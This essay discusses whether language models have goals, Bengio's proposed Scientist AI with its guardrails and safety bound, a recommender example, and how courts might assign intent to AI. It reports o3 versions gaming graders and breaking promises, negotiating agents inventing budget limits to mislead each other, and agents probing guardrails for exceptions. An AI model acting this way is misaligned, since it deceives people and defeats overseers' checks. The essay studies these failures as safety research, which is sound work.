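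The case for ascribing goals to language models is weakest for base models and stronger for models trained with rewards. For both kinds, behavioural evidence supports different claims than evidence about internal states.

| Model | What behaviour supports | What internal evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | As-if goals for the characters in its text, which change when the text does | Representations of what it predicts, such as an Othello board |
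| Trained by reward | As-if goals that prompts supply and, in some coding tasks, an as-if goal of satisfying the grader | Rough maps, short plans and, in at least one model, a representation of the grader that affects behaviour |

There is little support for the claim that a base model itself wants accurate predictions. Its training doesn't encourage it to make text easier to predict, and the goals of its characters are enough to explain text that seems to express a goal. A model trained by reward was not trained only to predict the next word, so that description can't be used as an argument against ascribing goals to it. But the represented goals that researchers have found so far cover a line of verse or a single task, so they aren't evidence of a lasting goal that the model pursues in every conversation.

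The best comparison still missing would start with a model that has had no reinforcement learning. Even the earliest o3 model that Højmark and colleagues tested had already had some. Researchers could train copies of a base model on the same documents about graders and test them, then put the original base model through reinforcement learning and repeat the experiment. If the base model followed the grader only in text about AI systems in training, but the later model also did so in ordinary coding work, that would be good evidence that reward had turned a character's goal into a more general tendency of the system.

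## The case for training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Predicting human text requires a model to keep track of people's goals, and training by reward can then teach it to pursue goals itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks engineers can avoid both problems by training a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to influence what happens. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

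In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed argument that a predictor could be trained to have no stake in outcomes. They argue that the core of their design, the Predictor, could forecast what agents will do, and even what its own forecasts will cause, without choosing forecasts for their effects. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, contrasts the Predictor with chatbots. Companies train chatbots to please people, which in effect trains them to choose what they write for its consequences.

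### Recording who said what

Scientist AI would learn from records that somebody made a claim, instead of learning to predict the words of a press release. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the Predictor would estimate whether it is true. Even "Hello!" would become a record that a particular person said hello. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would go into the data as facts.

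Suppose that 80% of products like this one are safe. Companies call safe products safe 95% of the time and unsafe products safe 90% of the time. After reading the company's statement, the Predictor should put the chance that the product is safe at

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%.

The company's statement that its product is safe barely changes the estimated probability that it is, because companies say much the same about unsafe products. If a laboratory then reports a fault, which laboratories do for 80% of unsafe products and 5% of safe ones, the estimate falls to about 21%. A model that had learned to continue the company's press releases would still write that the product is safe.

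For this to work, the Predictor has to distinguish "the product is safe" from "people say that the product is safe". So whenever a record contains a claim, a second component, the Explainer, must propose that the claim is true as a possible explanation for the record. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning of such claims because one fact can explain many records, such as the laboratory's report and a customer's complaint.

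They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would consist of claims, with few direct measurements to check them against. The Predictor might learn to answer with what well-informed people would say instead of what is true, and the two answers would match wherever those people are right. The difference should show up in product safety, since faults eventually cause measurable failures. It would be much harder to notice on a question that every expert gets wrong.

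### Training towards a fixed answer

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities produced by updating some initial beliefs on the data. The initial beliefs cover a vast range of theories about how the world works and favour simpler ones. Once engineers fix these beliefs and the data, every question has one correct probability, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Nobody could calculate these probabilities exactly, so engineers would train a neural network to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if this posterior is its only target. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data is poor or its approximation is rough.

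They also require **consequence-invariant training**, in which the effects of deploying a prediction never influence how the model is rewarded, penalised or selected. Fitting a click predictor to a fixed record of last year's clicks meets this requirement, but running ten versions on live readers and keeping the most accurate violates it. The requirement applies to choosing between saved versions of a model as well as adjusting its parameters. Engineers who later observe what a forecast caused may add this to the data for a new training run, but they can't use it to score the current run.

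Mathematically, the requirement is a symmetry. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecaster publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a move to the right, that becomes the real probability, so the forecaster could use its forecasts to steer the number. To bring the number to +5, it would have to favour moves to the right at both −3 and +3. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant forecaster that favours right at −3 must favour left equally strongly at +3, and therefore can't steer the number to +5.

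The Predictor could still steer the outcome to 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. The protection depends on the outcome having a counterpart that the initial beliefs treat as equally likely, and a bank run has no obvious counterpart. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed how far the protection extends. They require only the training process to be symmetrical, since a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors, and they concede that outsiders would find this symmetry hard to check.

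### Goals in the outer code

A Predictor that only estimates probabilities can't book a flight or repair a program. In this design, ordinary code called the scaffold surrounds the Predictor and decides which questions to ask it and what to do with the answers. Lu and Bengio imagine a scaffold that proposes installing a patch for a weakness in some software. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

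A scaffold instructed to maximise a reader's clicks over 100 days could still use an honest Predictor's answers to choose angry stories early on. The goal would be real and possibly harmful, but anyone allowed to read the scaffold's code could find it.

The guardrail is a rule in the scaffold that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The rule measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by

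ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70.

With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer but release one that raised the chance from 1% to only 1.2%, an increase of about 0.18. If the 0.18 increases from ten such releases added up, the chance would rise from 1% to about 6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched its target exactly.

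### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

No trained Predictor will match the target exactly, and some imperfect ones might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a limit for the whole system. This definition is about effects, so a Predictor can be dangerous whether or not it represents a goal.

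They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band have nearly the same training loss. Their theorem then states that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

**R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Suppose that no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and that training can make them at most 1,000 times more common. Then the probability of ending up with one is at most

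10⁻⁹ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. The proof is short. Training may move a Predictor from one band to another, but in every band the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands can't be higher.

The theorem doesn't establish that either number is small. If training could make dangerous Predictors a billion times more common, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 1, which is true of any probability. The case for safety therefore depends on the informal arguments about the two numbers.

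The argument that R_shell is small relies on how many errors a serious harm would require. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. To let this happen, it would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

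0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The errors of a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 underestimates every harm that builds up slowly. If that blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous Predictors would be at least 10⁻³. Bengio and colleagues offer the calculation that assumes independence only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't make that assumption. They acknowledge that their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare could fail if dangerous errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely without changing their loss much. Whether trained networks are like that is probably the most important empirical question for this proposal.

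R_shell is also hard to measure for accurate Predictors, where it matters most. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so researchers can't collect a sample of accurate untrained Predictors and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help.

They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. This removes the most obvious reason for training to favour them, but training could still do so by accident if some property that helps a network predict well also makes it dangerous. They suggest looking for this by comparing Predictors with similar loss and checking whether the information that guides training, such as the gradients, reveals which ones are dangerous.

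A simpler argument requires no assumption about C_bad, so it holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach its target, so if the target is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. However, this argument gives no way to tell how close a real model is to its target.

### Could it learn to steer, or become an agent by accident?

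One objection is that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to change the world so that it becomes easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that changing the world would not reduce those errors, because the current training run scores the system on a fixed dataset. This is their strongest reply, and it fits Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, in which learners almost never influenced their own data without an outer loop.

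The reply is weaker over years of use. LawZero or its customers will presumably replace a Predictor that performs badly. If they judge performance by what happened after deployment, they will be running an outer loop of their own. The requirements forbid this, but companies normally choose between versions of a product this way. Even if nobody selects on outcomes, later datasets will contain the effects of earlier forecasts, so the feedback loop continues from one training run to the next.

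Hubinger and colleagues raise the further worry that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would have to make coordinated errors on safety questions to cause serious harm. They expect networks that make such errors to be rare at every level of loss, whatever their internal workings. This reply therefore depends on the argument for the two numbers in the bound.

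Low average loss wouldn't rule out such a network. Suppose that safety questions carry 1% of the weight in training, and that one in 10,000 of them matters to a harmful plan. Adding 5 to the loss on each of those questions would raise the average by

0.01 × 0.0001 × 5 = 0.000005,

which engineers could easily miss.

Some critics doubt that the line between predictors and agents is clear enough to rely on. The 2025 proposal contrasted a chess program, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which has no such preference. Raymond D objected that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. Labelling its outputs "moves" would then make it a chess player without any change to the model.

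In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a co-author replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. In their view, a system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one scored directly on its answers is much less likely to, though it could become one by accident. Raymond D agreed about the spectrum and thought the paper's proposal pushed away from agency, but expected its protections to fail for systems with superhuman abilities.

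The co-author also explained why powerful agents are worrying. If people plan to respond differently to an agent's output, the agent will change the output to get the result it wants. A predictor that aims only at the truth gives the same answer however people plan to use it, though the co-author set self-fulfilling forecasts aside. This distinction is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, and it classifies the chess example sensibly. A rating that stays the same whether or not anyone will play the move gives no sign of a wish to win, even if a program that always plays the top-rated move wins every game.

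Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if training without outcomes is less efficient, developers will need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power might itself make agency more likely. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A public forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so it is unclear what an honest forecaster should publish. The 2025 proposal was to have the AI forecast an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes any reason for it to steer outcomes, but the forecast may be wrong once depositors read it.

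The 2026 design instead has the Predictor estimate what would happen if the scaffold published each possible forecast. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If several would, it chooses among them by rules people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none would, it can publish the one that comes closest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling, the lowest-risk rule would presumably select 10%.

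This makes the Predictor's own answers well defined and keeps training from selecting an outcome unnoticed. But the scaffold still determines how likely a bank run will be. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that picking the forecast that is "better" for humanity brings back the problem of deciding what an AI should want, which building a predictor was meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to people, who may choose badly or disagree, but the decision is at least easier to contest when someone has had to write it down.

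### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may contain information that its answers don't reflect. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge." In the solution Bengio and colleagues propose, the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns each reason a probability that affects the final answer. A plausible reason that doesn't support the conclusion should therefore conflict with the other probabilities and raise the loss. They concede that some knowledge might never be put into words.

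In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued for settling for a partial solution, in which the system might withhold information but wouldn't lie. That would often be good enough for a scientist asking about a new drug. For a guardrail, withholding could be as harmful as lying if the Predictor reported a low risk while its parameters held evidence of a high one.

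The design is supposed to prevent this through epistemic caution. With enough training, the Predictor should very rarely be confident when its target isn't. It should therefore report uncertainty on a question it hasn't resolved, and a cautious guardrail would then refuse. But "very rarely" refers to the questions people typically ask. An AI agent that keeps rewriting a plan until the guardrail accepts it is searching for the exceptions, and the paper leaves deliberate attacks of this kind to future work.

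### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers harm that comes from the Predictor's own coordinated errors. It excludes several other ways in which the system could do damage:

- People could misuse an honest Predictor, for example by asking it how to carry out an attack.
- The Predictor could make honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power, or because the data don't reveal a hazard.
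- Somebody could build a dangerous agent on top of it.
- Several Predictors could interact in ways that make them unsafe together, even if each is safe alone.

It also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the initial beliefs, and that people can describe the harm they want to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say describing the harm is very difficult, but they think an imperfect description is good enough for a guardrail.

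*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of building agents on top of the Predictor. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include a plan for building an AI agent to do it. The post also argues that a system must act on the world to discover causes, since correlations alone don't reveal them. That overstates the difficulty, because the Predictor could learn from records of other people's experiments. A stronger criticism is that an AI that can choose its own experiments may learn faster than one that waits for data, which would leave Scientist AI behind its competitors. In the 2026 design, the scaffold could gather information for the Predictor, but nobody has shown how well this would work.

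Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues describe what the software that labels claims and facts must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm. They also don't specify a training objective that provably has the required symmetry, though they believe one is possible. A developer would have to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. As a cheaper first experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining a language model on the labelled data to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

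In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no experimental test of the Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that could refute their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much less conclusive. Even if researchers could recognise every dangerous Predictor, and 1,000 independent training runs produced none, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. To support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence by counting alone, they would need about three million training runs.

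## What follows for safety analysis and responsibility

Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by the harm it would cause, whether or not it has a goal. Goals may still matter to safety researchers, who usually need to know about effects before they happen. In the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, two people discussed whether Dennett's stance can help predict them.

### Predicting what a system has never done

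In the post, jbkjr argued that a system is an agent if it looks like one and nobody has another way to predict it equally well.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed but thought this left a gap in the case for worrying about AI. The worry is that a system will do something new and catastrophic after deployment. The usual explanation is that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that people can predict the system well by taking the intentional stance, this explains very little. The stance has worked in observed situations, none of which involved human extinction, and Shah asked why we should expect it to keep working in one that does. Shah wanted other evidence, such as details of the mechanism or an analysis of which solutions training tends to find when several fit the data.

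The author replied that we can also require the ascribed beliefs and desires to predict behaviour in new situations. A description that can do this will probably have to match the real causes of the behaviour, so we need further assumptions about how the system works. Those assumptions explain why the description should still predict well in new situations, while the stance still defines what we mean by an agent. The author conceded that the stance alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, and Shah agreed with the whole reply.

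On this view, Shah is right about most of what matters for safety. The intentional stance can help us guess what a system might do next, but we need facts about the system's mechanism to be confident in the guess. Another commenter, Chris Leong, gave the example of a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Someone who thinks the ball wants to reach the corner of the table may predict its movements perfectly until somebody takes the magnet away.

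### Three sites with the same front page

Suppose three news sites have identical readers, who at first click on 7% of calm lead stories, 8% of angry ones and 5% of frightening health stories. After two weeks of angry stories, readers click on 10% of them. Two weeks of frightening health stories would also raise the click rate for those stories to 10%.

At the site with feedback alone, the software ranks stories by their chance of a click today, and engineers retrain it each night on the day's clicks. Angry stories come first because their chance of a click is 8% rather than 7%. These stories change the reader, but nothing in the training rewards that change.

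At the site with **selection for influence**, the company runs ten versions for 100 days and keeps the one with the most clicks. A version that leads with angry stories gets

14 × 8% + 86 × 10% ≈ 9.7 clicks per reader,

compared with 7 for one that leads with calm stories. If readers' tastes had stayed the same, angry stories would have brought in 8, so 1.7 of the extra 2.7 clicks come from changing the reader.

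At the site with a **represented goal**, the model has an internal state that stands for the reader's clicks over the coming months, and this state makes the model rank stories higher if they will increase those clicks. As a result, this site also puts angry stories first.

The description "It wants clicks over 100 days" predicts all three front pages equally well. Then the editors ban angry stories. Health scares would now bring in 9.3 clicks over 100 days and calm stories 7, but a health scare is less likely than a calm story to get a click on the first morning.

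| Site | Lead story just after the ban | Lead story after the next choice between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | Calm | Calm, if the company judges versions by the day's clicks |
| Selection for influence | Calm | Health scare, if one of the versions happens to favour them |
| Represented goal | Health scare, if the model has learned what they do to readers | Health scare, unless the new version lacks the goal |

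### Feedback alone: change how the site uses predictions

The ban keeps working where feedback alone causes the harm. The best evidence for this diagnosis is that every lead story got enough clicks that day to justify its position, and that the company never chose a model based on what readers did later. The retraining test suggested by Kenton and colleagues' definition would also give the same rankings with and without the link to readers' later tastes. The field evidence from X fits this diagnosis, since the feed changed whom people followed and nobody has shown that it was selected for that effect.

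The editors could subtract four percentage points from the predicted click rate of every angry story instead of imposing a complete ban. For a reader who now clicks on 10% of angry stories, the adjusted rate is 6%, so a calm story leads. The site would lose about three clicks per hundred mornings with that reader.

Retraining the model to give lower predictions for angry stories would be a mistake, because its predictions were correct. Retraining would make the model less accurate and hide an editorial decision in its parameters, when anyone could have read that decision in the ranking formula.

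The ranking change won't restore readers' earlier tastes, and publishers may respond to it. If they learn to write health scares that 9% of readers click on immediately, the software will put those first. Only the publishers will have changed their strategy, but to an observer the software will seem to have found a way around the editors. Engineers can check whether the software has changed by giving it a fixed pool of stories.

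### Selection for influence: change what wins

At the site that selects for influence, the harm stops after the ban but returns when the company next chooses a version. If the editors then ban health scares, a later comparison may favour another kind of habit-forming story. A tendency that returns only after the company has compared versions probably comes from the comparison, especially if versions that won long trials change readers more than versions that won short ones.

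The company could instead judge each version by the first day's clicks from new readers. A version that leads with health scares would then get 5 clicks per hundred readers and lose to one that leads with calm stories, which would get 7. Without the ban, a version that leads with angry stories would still win with 8, so the company would need the ranking change as well. It would also have to replace the version already in use, since the new rule only affects which version is chosen next.

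Short trials can miss benefits that take time to appear. If careful reporting slowly earns readers' trust, a version that favours it will look no better on the first day than one that doesn't. The company could keep the long trials and exclude only the clicks that come from changed tastes, but then it would have to estimate what readers would have clicked on if their tastes hadn't changed, which is difficult.

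### A represented goal: examine and retrain the model

A model that represents the goal can switch to health scares as soon as its inputs show that the angry stories have gone, even if its parameters are frozen. This representation gives Shah the reason he wanted for expecting such behaviour. A stored rule could produce the same switch, so engineers should block several routes to the goal in turn, and also alter the internal state that seems to represent it to see whether the rankings change as expected. No published study has found such a goal-representing state in a recommender.

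A new ranking rule might only give this model another obstacle to work around, so the company should take the model off the live site while engineers examine it and train a replacement. They should test the replacement in cases where the information available to it suggests that the old behaviour would score well. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested usually kept its promise if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it if the grader rewarded finishing the task. A company that tested that version only with a grader that rewarded honesty would think it had an honest model.

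### The cost of each mistake

If the company with feedback alone concludes that its software wants angry readers, it may spend months searching the model for that desire. Meanwhile, the software keeps showing people angry stories, which the four-point adjustment would have stopped in an afternoon. Talking about what the algorithm wants can also make the harm sound like something that happened to the company, even though its own staff chose to sort by clicks.

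The opposite mistake is to assume that feedback alone explains the behavior when the model also represents a goal. The editors ban angry stories, find none in a week of counting, and announce that they have fixed the problem. If the model represents the goal, the harm may already have moved to the health pages, which their count doesn't cover.

These mistakes rarely cost the same. If examining the model costs $200,000, and overlooking a represented goal would cost $20 million, a reliable examination is worth paying for whenever the chance of finding one exceeds

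200,000 / 20,000,000 = 1%.

If the examination would catch only half of such goals, the threshold is 2%. A company can act on a 2% chance without asserting that its software wants anything. The chance may well be lower than 2% for a click predictor trained on a fixed record of separate clicks. That would be much harder to argue for a language model trained by reward to complete long tasks.

A news site can reasonably start with the ranking change, read its own records of how it chose between versions, and look inside the model only if the harm returns. This approach works only if the first failure is tolerable. If a system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed, engineers would have to examine its mechanism before deployment.

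### An older dispute about tools and oracles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation working on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, in the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Karnofsky called it "a category error" to describe such software as wanting something, and thought much more capable AI could work the same way. The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an "oracle" of this kind and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted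 AI but could still be dangerous. A later essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adds that an oracle's answers might manipulate people into asking easier questions.

A news feed is arguably a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it displays a ranked list and the reader decides what to open. All three sites fit that description, so we can't use it to predict which of them will get around the ban.

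### How courts find intent

Courts have to assign responsibility whether or not engineers and philosophers agree about goals. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that they can, because legal intent has never depended on looking inside a mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court looked at what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer, not at what he privately meant. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge or intentions to the corporation. In tort law, which covers compensation for harm, people can count as intending a result they didn't want if they were substantially certain it would follow.

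Gervais and Nay therefore separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person, which they think it shouldn't be, from the question of when a court should treat its conduct as intentional and hold someone responsible for it. They suggest that judges consider five factors:

- how far the system acts without human direction
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles
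- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because the users are children.

Whether conduct counts as intentional can depend on the area of law, so the same conduct might qualify in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, which they cite, but they use it to allocate responsibility as well as to predict behavior. They set aside Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality for this purpose, because courts enforce a company's contracts even though the company's intent is also derived.

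Continuing past obstacles would count most heavily against the site with a represented goal. But it would be strange if the site with feedback alone escaped liability because its software stopped after the ban. Gervais and Nay avoid this result because tort law can also treat a deliberate design choice as a substitute for intent. If developers program a chatbot to maximise session length, and it does so by exploiting lonely users, Gervais and Nay regard the harm as a result of the design working as planned.

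American courts have taken some steps in this direction. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" as the platform's own conduct, so the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts didn't block the claim. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) followed the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The court refused to dismiss the case on the grounds of protected speech and let the claims proceed, but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

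A company that sorts stories by clicks intends to get clicks, but it may not intend to change its readers. Its responsibility for changing them would then depend largely on what it knew. If its own researchers report that the ranking makes readers angrier and its managers keep the ranking, they come closer to meeting the standard of substantial certainty.

Gervais and Nay support the persistence factor with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the test environment produced missing files, port conflicts and other failures. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never substituted a different objective. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and regularly misled each other, for instance by inventing budget limits. Although nobody had told them to do this, a company that lets such agents negotiate can now foresee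 it. The researchers' instructions supplied the objectives in both experiments, so the results show that agents can persist with goals people give them and find unexpected ways to pursue them, but not that agents acquire aims of their own.

### An aim that no one chose

Legal scholars use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that an autonomous system causes and no person intended. Selection for influence is a good example. The ten versions differed partly by chance, and an analyst kept the one with the most clicks, but nobody at the company decided to frighten readers about their health.

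Gervais and Nay would close most of this gap with the law of agency, under which people who delegate a broad task bear the risk of how their agent carries it out. A company that sets software to "optimise engagement" has done this. Someone there also chose to judge the versions by 100 days of clicks, and could have measured how the winning version affected readers. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge might not protect the company, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Gervais and Nay add that judges could draw unfavourable conclusions when a company controls a system and can't reconstruct its behaviour. This would give companies a reason to keep the test records that outside researchers lack.

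Several companies are often involved. Suppose a newspaper licenses a model from an AI developer, and a contractor connects it to the site. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls, which suggests looking at who can apply each remedy. The newspaper can change the ranking, so it should be responsible for harm from feedback alone. Whoever sets the rule for choosing between versions should be responsible for what that rule selects. Only the developer can properly examine and retrain the model, so a represented goal is mainly the developer's responsibility, unless the newspaper saw warning signs and kept the model running.

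The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They point out that the law can deal with such agents by requiring reasonable behaviour instead of ascribing intent. This looks simpler in the case of the news sites, because a court could ask whether the company took sensible precautions without deciding whether the software was aiming at anything. Intent would still matter where the law requires it, as it does for some crimes.

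Responsibility for an aim that no one chose is hardest to assign in criminal law. Gervais and Nay reject convicting the software because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They would focus on people who knew of a serious and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. If a model acquired a harmful goal that nobody had reason to suspect, perhaps no one would be guilty. For compensation, they suggest compulsory insurance or a shared fund, which could pay injured readers without proof of whose aim it was. Insurers would need to charge more to companies that select models by long trials without measuring the effects on users. Otherwise, insurance would weaken the incentive to check for those effects.
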